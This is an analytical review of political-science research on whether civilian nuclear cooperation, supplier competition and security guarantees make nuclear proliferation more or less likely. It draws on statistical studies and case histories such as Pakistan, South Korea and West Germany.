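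Such comparisons must also account for other differences between countries. A rich industrial country can both attract nuclear trade and afford a bomb, so nuclear trade and weapons may be correlated even if the trade has no effect. Researchers therefore usually control for income, industrial capacity, rivalries, recent military disputes, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and openness to trade.

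### The most sensitive technology

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers a much narrower kind of help. It counts a country as having received "sensitive nuclear assistance" if another state helped it design or build nuclear weapons, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It excludes scientific exchanges, research and power reactors, and fuel services. Kroenig required at least two sources to confirm each case and found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000.

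Foreign nuclear help can spare a country years of trial and error. Centrifuges spin at about 300 metres a second, and inexperienced engineers often lose control of them. Iraq tried several methods of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 and failed with most of them. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, its technicians stayed until the plant was working. In 1958 Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

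Of the 156 countries in the analysis, twelve received such help. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear weapons by 2000, a rate of 25%. Six of the other 144 countries also acquired them, a rate of about 4%.

After controlling for income, industrial capacity, politics and security, Kroenig estimates that sensitive assistance raises the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year by 711%, or to about eight times the risk without it. The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 2 times to 28 times. For example, if a country without help has a 0.1% chance of getting the bomb each year, an eightfold increase would raise its chance over twenty years from 2% to 15%.

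Kroenig also tried matching, which compares recipients with the non-recipients that most resemble them in income, rivalries and the other measures. The estimated risk for recipients rose to about 13 times that of similar non-recipients. But he could not match countries on how much their governments wanted a bomb. A third comparison partly addresses this problem by including only 18 countries that already had weapons programmes. Among them, sensitive help multiplied the chance of success by about four, with a range from barely above 1 to 17.

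The results also depend heavily on China, Israel and Pakistan. Removing any one of them makes little difference, but removing any two makes the effect statistically insignificant. Extending the period to 2006 would add North Korea, which received Pakistani help from 1997 and tested a bomb nine years later. But IAEA analysis had concluded by 1992 that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs, so the Pakistani help can't explain all of its success.

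Some other classifications are also debatable. Kroenig says Egypt failed because suppliers kept turning it down, but also lists it as receiving French help with reprocessing in 1980. Brazil is on the list because of its deal with West Germany, even though the German enrichment process was disappointing and the Brazilian navy developed its own centrifuges.

A bigger limitation for judging safe alternatives is that most of the successful recipients were not given one. The Soviet Union helped China partly to strengthen it against an American attack. France gave Israel a bomb design, and China gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium. None of these suppliers was trying to make a weapons programme unnecessary. The study is good evidence that an offer should exclude enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapons know-how, but it provides much less evidence about the danger of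 an offer that does exclude them.

### The dispute over ordinary reactors

Kroenig also checked whether foreign help with ordinary reactors had the same effect. Countries that had ever received help to build a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the difference was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. He suggests that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working, with countries giving up the chance to build a bomb in return for help with research and electricity.

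This conflicts with Fuhrmann, who found reactors and training dangerous too. The two studies may disagree because they measure help differently. The reactor test measures only whether a country ever received help with a reactor, so a country with a single small research reactor counts the same as a country that has sent hundreds of engineers abroad and bought several kinds of equipment. Counting agreements distinguishes these two countries, but it may give a promise to exchange scientists the same weight as a contract for a reactor. One reactor under inspection might do little harm even if help that accumulates over many years is dangerous.

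Selection could also explain the disagreement if suppliers build reactors mostly in countries they trust, while less trusted countries sign agreements with anyone willing.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studies technical cooperation, the IAEA's programme of training, advice and equipment for its members. According to Miller, they find that states receiving aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to reprocessing, are more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Like Fuhrmann, Brown and Kaplow find a danger in help that both sides regard as peaceful. But they are closer to Kroenig's view that the type of technology matters, because their result concerns fuel-cycle aid and not the IAEA's other work, such as helping members treat cancer and control insect pests.

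Together, the three studies make a stronger case against spreading fuel-making skills than against supplying reactors. A contract for fuel alone should carry less risk than either, since it passes on few skills. Its main danger is the plutonium in the spent fuel, which the supplier can take back, as Russia agreed to do at Bushehr.

### Whether the ambition came first

Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded to Fuhrmann's article, and Fuhrmann replied, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), published in the same journal a year after the article.

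Reverse causation is a serious problem for any study of this kind. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements, because they bring skills and cover. Agreements would then predict weapons programmes even if they delivered no useful help.

A companion study of the same agreements provides a partial answer. Fuhrmann finds that suppliers give civilian help to strengthen their allies, to improve relations with their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. If suppliers have their own reasons for helping, the number of agreements a country signs depends on more than what that country wanted. However, a shared enemy can both attract a supplier's help and give the recipient a reason to want a bomb, so researchers have to separate the effect of the help from the effect of the rivalry.

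Suppliers may also seek out countries that are considering building a bomb. American officials did this when they offered India space projects, and donors sometimes do it in Spaniel's model. If suppliers choose countries this way, help would go to high-risk countries even if it did not increase the risk.

The finding about crises is better evidence that the help itself matters. If a government signed agreements because it had already decided to build a bomb, a later crisis should make less difference to what it did. But governments often see threats coming, and a leader who expects trouble with a neighbour in ten years might start acquiring nuclear skills now. The order of events would still be civilian help, then a crisis, then a bomb programme.

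Another problem is that some nuclear power agreements did not lead to power reactors. Miller lists 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements related to nuclear power but did not begin building a power reactor between 1945 and 2003. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued nuclear weapons at some point, according to the classification Miller uses. Power reactors can't explain those five weapons programmes, because none of the five countries began building one in that period.

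Other nuclear help might still explain some of these cases. Iraq bought the Osiraq research reactor from France, and Fuhrmann thinks Iraq probably intended to use it for military purposes. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981. Alternatively, some of these governments may have signed agreements because they were already interested in a bomb. Comparing agreements that led to deliveries with agreements that lapsed would help test this. If both predicted weapons programmes equally well, the agreements would mainly reflect an existing interest in a bomb.

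Secrecy adds to the problem of having so few cases. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that researchers cannot be sure which states had weapons programmes or when those programmes began and ended. According to Miller, researchers have reported more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation, about twice the number of decisions to pursue a bomb in his own data. When the political scientist Mark Bell retested the published predictors in many different combinations, most of the correlations proved weak. Weak correlations make precise estimates of the danger from civilian help hard to trust, but they do not show that the help is harmless.

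### When foreign help is wasted

A country may also be unable to use what it receives. Kroenig cites a 2005 argument by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery that countries will struggle to build a bomb without tacit knowledge. People acquire this kind of skill by doing a job and can't fully write it down, such as hearing that a centrifuge is about to fail. Montgomery went further in *Stop Helping Me* (2013), arguing that nuclear assistance can sometimes impede a programme.

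Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) attributes many slow or failed weapons programmes to rulers who manage their scientists badly. Foreign help can make bad management worse. A ruler who can buy a finished plant has less reason to be patient with local researchers, and may switch from one imported technology to another before anyone has mastered the first. Good scientists who train abroad may also decide to stay there.

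Libya and Pakistan are both on Kroenig's list of states that received help with reprocessing, enrichment and weapon design. Pakistan built a bomb, but Libya, which bought its technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, gave up its programme in 2003 without having come close. Bad management is one possible explanation, but Libya also had only a few years to use its purchases and was under sanctions for part of that time. Pakistan also had many more trained engineers, and Chinese technicians on site.

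Industrial capacity has an even larger effect than sensitive help in Kroenig's estimates. The risk of acquiring the bomb is about 31 times as high for a country that makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity as for a similar country below that threshold. Foreign help therefore probably makes the most difference to a country with competent engineers and a working industry but little nuclear experience. A country with very little industry may waste the help, and a highly industrialised one could manage without it. India in the 1950s fits the middle description quite well, as do several countries now considering their first power reactors.

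It is risky for a supplier to assume that a customer lacks the skill to use sensitive nuclear knowledge. Reactors last for decades, and the customer may gain that skill before the reactor closes.

### Conditions on the help

India's 1974 test led most major suppliers to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) argues that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance has overlooked this change. Its case studies find that the prospect of nuclear technology persuaded states to join these agreements, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which meant that any later decision to build a bomb would have worse consequences for them. In the make-or-buy model, help on these terms lowers C but also raises S.

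The change makes a repeat of CIRUS less likely, since a supplier today would insist on inspections. It would not necessarily prevent a repeat of the Tehran experiments, which Iran carried out while a member of the treaty. Fuhrmann says Iran, Iraq, Libya and South Korea showed how easily a motivated state can get around the rules. He would require customers to give up enrichment and reprocessing, so they could not use the knowledge they gain from civilian help to make their own bomb material.

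One supplier cannot easily impose that condition if others will sell without it, as West Germany did when it sold to Brazil. Miller cites research suggesting that competition between suppliers can lead to a "race to the bottom" in export standards.

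## How civilian nuclear programmes can expose and restrain a weapons effort

A country that builds power reactors with foreign help gains nuclear skills, but foreigners also learn more about what it is doing and can threaten to withhold that help. Miller argues that these two political effects largely offset the gain in skills. In the make-or-buy model, help with reactors lowers C, the cost of building a bomb, while exposure and dependence raise S, the penalty a state expects for building one.

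A civilian nuclear programme can expose a weapons effort in several ways. A power programme buys equipment and materials abroad year after year, which gives intelligence agencies chances to track the orders and infiltrate the programme. Its reactors, research centres and scientists are also obvious targets to watch. Most power reactors come under safeguards as well, either because the country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or because the supplier insists.

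A civilian nuclear programme can make a country dependent on foreign suppliers for fuel and parts. When Miller wrote in 2017, 31 countries had working power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common kind. A country that enriches its own uranium to escape this dependence attracts suspicion.

Relying on foreign suppliers for fuel can also push a country to build an enrichment plant, as Argentine officials said it did in their case. A buyer has a reason to make its own fuel if the supplier might cut it off regardless of the buyer's conduct, but if only seeking a bomb would end the supply, the buyer has a reason not to seek one.

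### Power reactors and the decision to seek a bomb

Miller counts a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it has a power reactor, not just a research reactor, in operation or under construction. To identify weapons programmes, he uses a list compiled by the political scientist Christopher Way. A country on that list counts as pursuing a bomb once it takes an important step towards one, such as a decision by cabinet-level officials, movement towards making a weapon, or the development of technology with no other use.

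Between 1945 and 2009, 28 states had nuclear energy programmes but never pursued weapons, including several in dangerous regions, such as Japan, Finland and both Germanys. This count is slightly inflated because it includes Czechoslovakia as well as its two successor states, and four countries whose reactors never ran.

Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons in or after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid. Ten of them had a nuclear energy programme at some point during the pursuit, but only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan started the energy programme first. Iran is a doubtful case, because work on its reactor had stopped by the time it began seeking weapons during its war with Iraq. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before its pursuit began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

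This order of events is good evidence that power reactors seldom lead countries to want a bomb. It is weaker evidence on whether reactors make a bomb easier to build, because the training and imports begin years before a reactor starts up. Pakistan's first power reactor, for example, began operating only eleven months after the country launched its weapons programme.

Miller also compared how often countries with and without reactors started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000, and how often those programmes succeeded. The p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

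| Outcome | With power reactors | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began pursuing weapons (reactor operating) | 1 in 592 country-years (0.17%) | 14 in 5,606 (0.25%) | 0.70 |
| Began pursuing weapons (reactor operating or under construction) | 4 in 780 (0.51%) | 11 in 5,418 (0.20%) | 0.10 |
| Acquired weapons, having pursued them | 4 of 9 countries (44%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 0.58 |

The second row has four cases rather than five, presumably because Miller asked whether a country already had a reactor programme the year before it began pursuing weapons. On this broader definition, energy programmes look dangerous. Miller then ran nine regressions to account for other differences between countries, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls. Countries with energy programmes were less likely to pursue weapons in seven of the regressions, but none of the nine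 results was statistically significant.

The result least favourable to Miller's argument uses the broader definition and does not control for wealth or industry. It implies that an energy programme multiplies the odds of pursuing weapons by about 2.7, with a p-value of 0.09. Dropping Iran reduces the figure to about 2.1. With Iran included, controlling for income and industrial capacity reduces it to 1.4. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

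An effect can be real even if the result is not statistically significant. The p-value of 0.09 implies a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 9 around the estimate of 2.7. If the margin of error is similar after controlling for income and industry, the range around the estimate of 1.4 runs from about 0.4 to 4.4. An energy programme might then halve the odds of a weapons programme or quadruple them. Miller accepts that the tests are weak, but points out that most of his estimates are small and negative, which would be surprising if the effect were strongly positive. That is a fair reply to people who say power reactors give countries a start on building a bomb. But fifteen decisions are too few to support his conclusion that the overall effect is near zero.

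The figures for acquiring weapons are weaker still. Miller counts North Korea as having no energy programme, although it briefly had power reactors under construction in the early 2000s as part of a deal with the United States. Counting it as having one changes the success rates to 50% for countries with an energy programme and 28.5% for those without. In most other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, countries without energy programmes succeeded at least as often as those with them.

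### Why counts of agreements give a different answer

Fuhrmann found that civilian nuclear agreements make weapons programmes more likely. He and Miller could both be right, because they measure different things. A country can sign many agreements on training, materials and research reactors without ever starting a power reactor. It then gains skills but has no nuclear power industry to lose. Cancelling an agreement with such a country, or ending its technical aid from the IAEA, would hurt it much less than cutting off fuel would hurt a country with nuclear power stations.

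On this reading, the riskiest recipient is a country with a capable research programme and little else that depends on foreign suppliers. India in the 1960s roughly fit that description, because its CIRUS research reactor started up nine years before the Tarapur power station. The explanation is plausible, but Miller did not compare countries with and without power reactors that had similar numbers of agreements, which would have tested it directly. He left agreements out of his main models because they might be one of the ways a power programme leads to a bomb.

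### How well American intelligence judged weapons programmes

Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries pursuing weapons to test whether power programmes expose weapons work. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had already judged whether each assessment underestimated, overestimated or correctly estimated the country's progress.

Of the 27 assessments of countries with power reactors operating or under construction, 4 were too low, 13 were too high and 10 were right. Of the 33 assessments of other countries, 17 were too low, 5 were too high and 11 were right. Analysts were therefore much less likely to miss progress in a country with a power programme, but mainly because they were more suspicious, and they were hardly more likely to be correct (37% against 33%). Results were slightly better for countries with reactors already in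 operation, with fewer errors in both directions.

The sample is also limited because governments choose what to declassify and may prefer not to release their worst failures. Several of the 60 assessments concern the same country, so they are not all independent tests. South Africa is an exception, because American analysts mostly underestimated its weapons programme even though the country was building power reactors.

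Suspicion can still deter a weapons effort, because a state that expects close attention may decide that a secret programme is too risky. But a government that expects suspicion whatever it does gains less from restraint. These data cover only countries that were seeking weapons, so they do not show how often analysts wrongly suspected countries that were not.

Among countries pursuing nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, those with energy programmes were also more often under American nuclear sanctions, in 29% of country-years compared with 8.9% for those without. The difference remains after Miller controls for alliances and for tougher American laws from 1977. This may be partly because a country with a nuclear power industry has more to sanction.

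### The secret route

A government that wants a bomb can avoid this attention by not building power reactors. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and thought that Iraq would need to buy a large reactor, preferably a power reactor, to have a weapons capability by the 1990s. By the Gulf War of 1990–91, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

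Israel began secretly building a reactor and reprocessing plant with French help in the late 1950s. American intelligence learned of the weapons programme a few years later but tended to underestimate its progress through the 1960s.

The United States noticed a new reactor in North Korea in 1982, two years after construction began, and realised in 1984 that it was larger than first thought and better suited to making plutonium. American officials were not convinced that the country wanted a bomb until 1989. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992, by which time it had probably made enough plutonium for a bomb.

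Centrifuges are easier to hide than reactors. Miller draws on *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), in which the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argues that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run its own centrifuges. Such a plant needs no reactor and gives off almost no detectable signs, and most countries that developed centrifuges by themselves did so unnoticed. If Kemp is right, refusing to sell a country power reactors would not keep it from building a bomb and would leave outsiders knowing less about its work.

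Kroenig's evidence that inexperienced engineers struggle with centrifuges is less alarming. The secret route also has a poor record. Of the eight countries in Miller's data that pursued weapons without an energy programme, five failed, including Syria, whose hidden reactor Israel destroyed in 2007.

A country can also run an open nuclear programme and a secret one at the same time. Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret while Russian engineers were openly finishing the Bushehr power plant. A civilian power programme exposes the sites that suppliers and inspectors visit and draws attention to the rest of the country, but it can leave other facilities hidden.

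### When a supplier could stop the fuel

Sweden is the best example of civilian supply drawing a country away from a bomb. Its planners set up the energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. But by the early 1960s the reactors depended on American heavy water, and using them for a bomb would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with the United States. A reprocessing plant would not make commercial sense until 1975. In 1963, Swedish officials concluded that switching to light-water reactors and buying American enriched uranium, which came with inspections, would be cheaper.

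The United States had kept its uranium cheap partly to encourage that choice. The historian Thomas Jonter, whom Miller quotes, found that Sweden grew dependent on American technology "despite contrary intentions". Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but the low price of the safe alternative contributed to the decision without an open threat.

The United States explicitly threatened Taiwan's civilian nuclear programme. Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy, officials expected nuclear power to provide half of its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present said they had to accept American demands. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, but Washington had also threatened its security ties and aid. In Japan, which has never actively pursued a bomb, nuclear industry officials opposed even considering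 one after North Korea's 2006 test, because doing so might harm their plans for reprocessing.

Miller uses these cases, along with South Korea, to check that the argument is plausible, not to prove it. All four countries were friendly with the United States, which makes them easy cases.

The four countries that acquired weapons while they had energy programmes show when the threat of sanctions fails. France chose power reactors that needed no imported fuel and could also make plutonium for bombs, and the United States did not threaten sanctions. South Africa did face sanctions, but its leaders believed that apartheid would keep the sanctions in place even if they gave up the bomb. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other aims seemed more important.

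### Whether the offer or the policing deserves the credit

Miller attributes the restraints largely to governments that worked to prevent proliferation. The French case supports this view, since France's power reactors helped make its bomb when nobody was threatening to punish it. Without inspections, intelligence and a believable threat of punishment, a power programme mostly makes a bomb easier to build.

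South Korea's attempt to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s shows the offer and the pressure separately. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe uses archival records to reconstruct the episode in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). The Ford administration doubted it could simply forbid the purchase, so it suggested a multinational reprocessing centre instead. The South Koreans were enthusiastic at first because they hoped to play the Americans off against the French.

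Washington then turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw if it received compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States told Seoul that it would stop financing the reactors it had already sold and end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

The new offer alone had strengthened South Korea's bargaining position, and the pressure changed its decision. But much of that pressure consisted of threats to withdraw civilian help, which would have been empty if South Korea had not already wanted the reactors. The offer and the pressure therefore both contributed, and it would be a mistake to expect reactor sales alone to have the same effect.

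Selection might also explain some of the restraint, because the countries that build power reactors may be the ones that want electricity more than bombs. Miller finds little sign that suppliers refused reactors to dangerous customers, and Libya is the only case he cites in which they succeeded. But he also finds that countries with energy programmes are more likely to have nuclear-armed allies, and so have less need for a bomb of their own. His models control for these alliances, but not for what leaders privately wanted.

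Miller's measure of pursuit also leaves out most hedging. Of 21 countries that have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, 15 had energy programmes. Miller replies that such countries cannot start a nuclear war, and that detection and sanctions often explain why they stopped short of a bomb. Sweden and South Korea fit that description. Other countries might never have had the option of a bomb without a power programme to justify their enrichment or reprocessing facilities.

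### Competition between suppliers

A threat to withhold fuel or reactors is weaker if the customer can buy them elsewhere. Gheorghe argues that competition between suppliers largely determines how far nuclear weapons spread. Buyers use competing offers to get better technology, lower prices and weaker inspections. The great powers try to stop this by organising suppliers into a cartel, which is easier when the great powers are not bitter rivals and easiest when one of them dominates.

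In Gheorghe's account, Romania used competition between nuclear suppliers to avoid a safe alternative. Its prime minister told Soviet leaders in March 1967 that Romania would probably build nuclear weapons if it could. That December, the Soviet Union offered Romania a light-water reactor on condition that Romania bought Soviet fuel and returned the spent fuel. Russia later supplied Iran's Bushehr reactor on much the same terms.

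Romania went to Western companies instead. Canada's bid was so generous that the head of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?" Canada agreed to supply five heavy-water reactors, which produce more plutonium than light-water ones. In 1978 Romania bought hot cells from a French firm that charged less than its American rival and accepted less intrusive inspections. Romanian scientists used them to extract plutonium in 1985.

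After India's 1974 test, the United States and the Soviet Union brought the main exporters into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed not to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none. In 1992 the group also began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities. Gheorghe counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990 and one from 1991 to 2014. South Africa also gave up its weapons in that last period.

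The pattern is consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union are two of the first seven, and neither needed a competitive market. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, shortly before the suppliers organised. Romania abandoned its ambitions soon after a revolution overthrew the ruler behind them, so the tighter market may not have been decisive. The cartel also had gaps at first. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) finds that Washington had only partial success with its allies. It could bargain with France but had little to offer West Germany.

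Gheorghe expected proliferation to rise sharply as China and Russia challenged American dominance. No new country is known to have acquired the bomb since North Korea, but weapons programmes take so long that this is only mild evidence against the forecast. Cooperation within the suppliers' group is already weakening. China has sold reactors to Pakistan despite the group's rules, and members cannot agree whether to admit India.

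The United States has meanwhile lost most of its reactor business. Miller notes that only four of the 60 reactors under construction in 2017 were American exports. Chinese and Russian designs accounted for 94% of reactor construction starts over the past decade, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

Much of that is China building at home. China had 36 of the 66 reactors under construction at the start of 2026. *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* lists only China, France and Russia as building commercial reactors abroad. China's main export design, the Hualong One, operates in only one foreign country, Pakistan, where Chinascope counts two units.

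Russia is by far the largest exporter of nuclear reactors. It had at least 20 under construction in seven countries in February, according to CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* (2026). Rosatom, the state nuclear company, puts the number at 26 and has contracts for about 40, according to www1.ru's *Rosatom launches global construction* (2026).

These customers still depend on a foreign supplier, in some ways more than before. At Akkuyu in Turkey, Rosatom is building four reactors that it will own and operate. Under this arrangement, which Russia introduced in 2010, the supplier controls the fuel and the waste for the life of the plant. Russia could therefore still threaten to cut off supply, but that decision would be Moscow's, and Russia kept supplying Bushehr while Iran enriched uranium at Natanz.

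The United States can still use trade, finance and security ties as leverage, as it did when it persuaded other countries to join its sanctions on Iran before the 2015 agreement. Miller also wants it to sell more reactors, and therefore opposes requiring every customer to renounce enrichment and reprocessing, a condition Fuhrmann supports.

Varnum's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation* gives an example that supports Miller's argument. Turkey wanted a nuclear agreement with the United States, but interviews in Ankara and Istanbul suggest it would not have given up its right to enrich uranium. Washington held the agreement back until Turkey tightened its export controls, which mattered because Turkish nationals had been involved in Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. The agreement took effect in 2008. Advocates of requiring countries to give up enrichment reply that many governments want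 American approval enough to accept that condition, even when they can buy reactors elsewhere.

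## Trading reactors, arms and protection for nuclear restraint

Reactor fuel is a poor substitute for a bomb for a government that wants to deter an enemy. Other states have tried to satisfy such governments by promising to defend them, selling them conventional arms or paying them, and have sometimes included civilian reactors in the offer. In the make-or-buy model, these offers mostly work by lowering W, the value of the bomb itself.

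### Protection as a substitute for a bomb

A security guarantee is a promise to defend another country, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An ally that believes the promise gets much of the protection its own bomb would provide. It also learns little about building one, so a guarantee carries less risk of spreading weapons knowledge than reactors or training do. The danger, as Lanoszka (2018) explains in *Atomic Assurance*, is that an ally that feels safe may provoke its enemies and drag its protector into a war. If the protector hedges its promise to avoid this, the ally starts to fear abandonment.

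Countries with American security guarantees appear to have considered nuclear weapons more often than others, probably because the United States tends to protect rich countries with dangerous neighbours, which have both the means and the motive to build a bomb. According to Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, 12 of the 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, or 44%. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have considered the bomb since 1945. Subtracting Miller's 12 leaves roughly 18 among the other 130 or so countries in Kroenig's data, or 14%. This comparison is crude because the lists use different definitions.

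Studies that try to account for such differences disagree. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) use a statistical analysis of many countries and a case study of South Korea, and find that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, Reiter (2014) tests three kinds of commitment separately. He finds strong evidence that stationing nuclear weapons in a country reduces its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and none that foreign troops do. Another analysis, cited by Lanoszka, finds that countries with a nuclear-armed protector are about as likely as others to have a weapons programme, but less likely to take it further.

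Selection could also distort the result for stationed weapons, if the United States sent them mainly to allies it trusted. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments*, examined the more than twenty states that have hosted foreign nuclear weapons and found that worries about proliferation had little to do with where the weapons went. This makes Reiter's finding easier to believe. But selection could still come from the hosts, because a government planning its own bomb might refuse foreign ones.

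Lanoszka disagrees with Reiter about troops, which he considers the most convincing part of a guarantee. Troops can slow an invasion, and their deaths would make it hard for the protector to stay out. Before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch said that "one single private soldier" from Britain would be enough, because France would make sure he was killed. But Lanoszka's argument is mainly about sudden withdrawals. A country whose American garrison shrinks by a third still has American troops, so a comparison of countries with and without them could miss the alarm the cut caused.

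### West Germany and the threat to leave

West Germany had perhaps the strongest security guarantee the United States has ever given. It was a member of NATO and hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops, along with nuclear weapons to which its own soldiers had physical access. It promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, but it still joined a short-lived project with France and Italy to develop them, soon after the press reported in the mid-1950s that the United States was planning large troop cuts.

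In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) concludes from this case that a protector may have to threaten to abandon an ally as well as promise to defend it. An ally in danger can never be certain of its protector's future intentions, so it will want both the guarantee and a bomb, and the protector has to make it choose. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces.

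Suppose an ally values American protection at 60, a bomb without that protection at 50, and both together at 80, and that building the bomb would cost 10. These numbers are invented. If the United States will stay whatever happens, the ally does better to build, since it gets 70 with the bomb and 60 without it. If the United States would abandon an ally that built a bomb, building yields only 40, so the ally abstains. A stronger country that values a bomb by itself at 75 builds even if it loses American protection, since it gets 65 rather than 60.

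The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* reports that President Kennedy told the British the United States would think about "hauling out" of Europe if West Germany broke its 1954 promise. In November 1961, Kennedy asked Chancellor Konrad Adenauer whether he still stood by the promise.

Lanoszka objects that a threat to leave may strengthen the fear that made the ally want a bomb. In the example, if the threat makes the ally doubt the guarantee so much that its value falls to 35, the ally builds, because building is worth 40. He also doubts that American threats decided the outcome in West Germany. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 28 November 1969, a few weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, which required a clear renunciation of nuclear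 weapons. His predecessor had governed in coalition with politicians who detested the treaty. The Nixon administration mostly kept out of the argument, and an American document from the time credits the "absence of pressure" with reducing German resistance.

Lanoszka accepts that the alliance limited what West Germany could do. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr warned in 1968 that refusing to sign would strain relations with "our protector, the United States" and isolate the country from its other allies. Gerzhoy's and Lanoszka's views are therefore closer than they first appear. An ally that depends on American troops can work out for itself what it might lose, so an explicit threat may add little. Both also think the guarantee alone did not end West Germany's interest in a bomb.

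Miller admires Gerzhoy's article but asks why an ally that could foresee such pressure would start a programme. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for punishing allies over nuclear weapons until the 1970s. He also thinks it is unclear how much reassurance is enough. West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons revived in the 1960s after President Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, even though American troops were still in the country.

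### South Korea and Pakistan

In the 1970s, the United States tried to persuade two allies, South Korea and Pakistan, not to buy reprocessing plants from France. It succeeded only with South Korea.

South Korea became interested in a nuclear bomb after the United States moved to withdraw troops. President Nixon announced in 1969 that allies would have to do more to defend themselves, and in March 1970 his government told President Park Chung-hee that it would cut American forces in South Korea from 63,000 to 42,000. North Korea was receiving large arms shipments from the Soviet Union and China at the time. According to Cleary, a new South Korean weapons committee recommended pursuing a bomb, and Park decided in December 1974 to go ahead.

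Besides threatening to end nuclear trade, Washington threatened to withdraw its remaining troops, without which South Korea would have struggled to deter the North. In August 1975 the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told Park that the United States could deter Soviet nuclear threats but South Korea could not, and that a South Korean bomb would give Moscow a justification for threatening the country. Park's government dropped the French plant around the end of that year.

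The success did not last. Jimmy Carter campaigned for president on a promise to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a weapons programme by offering the same "nuclear umbrella" it gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but South Korea continued to violate safeguards into the early 1980s. Lanoszka concludes that it is easier to keep an ally from becoming interested in a bomb than to end that interest later. He also thinks South Korea's reliance on American money and technology did more to stop the French purchase than the threat to leave.

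Pakistan had much less American protection to lose. The United States had stopped arms sales to both sides when Pakistan fought India in 1965, and Pakistan lost its eastern half in another war with India in 1971. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took power after that defeat and within weeks told his scientists to build a bomb. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Pakistan asked the United States for a security guarantee and permission to buy arms. President Ford refused the guarantee but lifted the arms embargo in February 1975, though few weapons followed.

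In August 1976 the Ford administration offered Pakistan 100 A-7 attack aircraft if it gave up reprocessing. After Carter won the election that November, Ford's officials warned repeatedly that Carter's administration might "make an example" of Pakistan. Bhutto still refused. Kissinger had chosen to put only the A-7s at stake, not other military aid. He recognised that the threat was weak because Pakistan was receiving so few American arms that withholding them would change little.

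France cancelled Pakistan's reprocessing plant in 1978 under American pressure. American intelligence had expected this to sharply reduce the odds of a Pakistani bomb, but Pakistan still wanted one, and Abdul Qadeer Khan was already working on another route, uranium enrichment.

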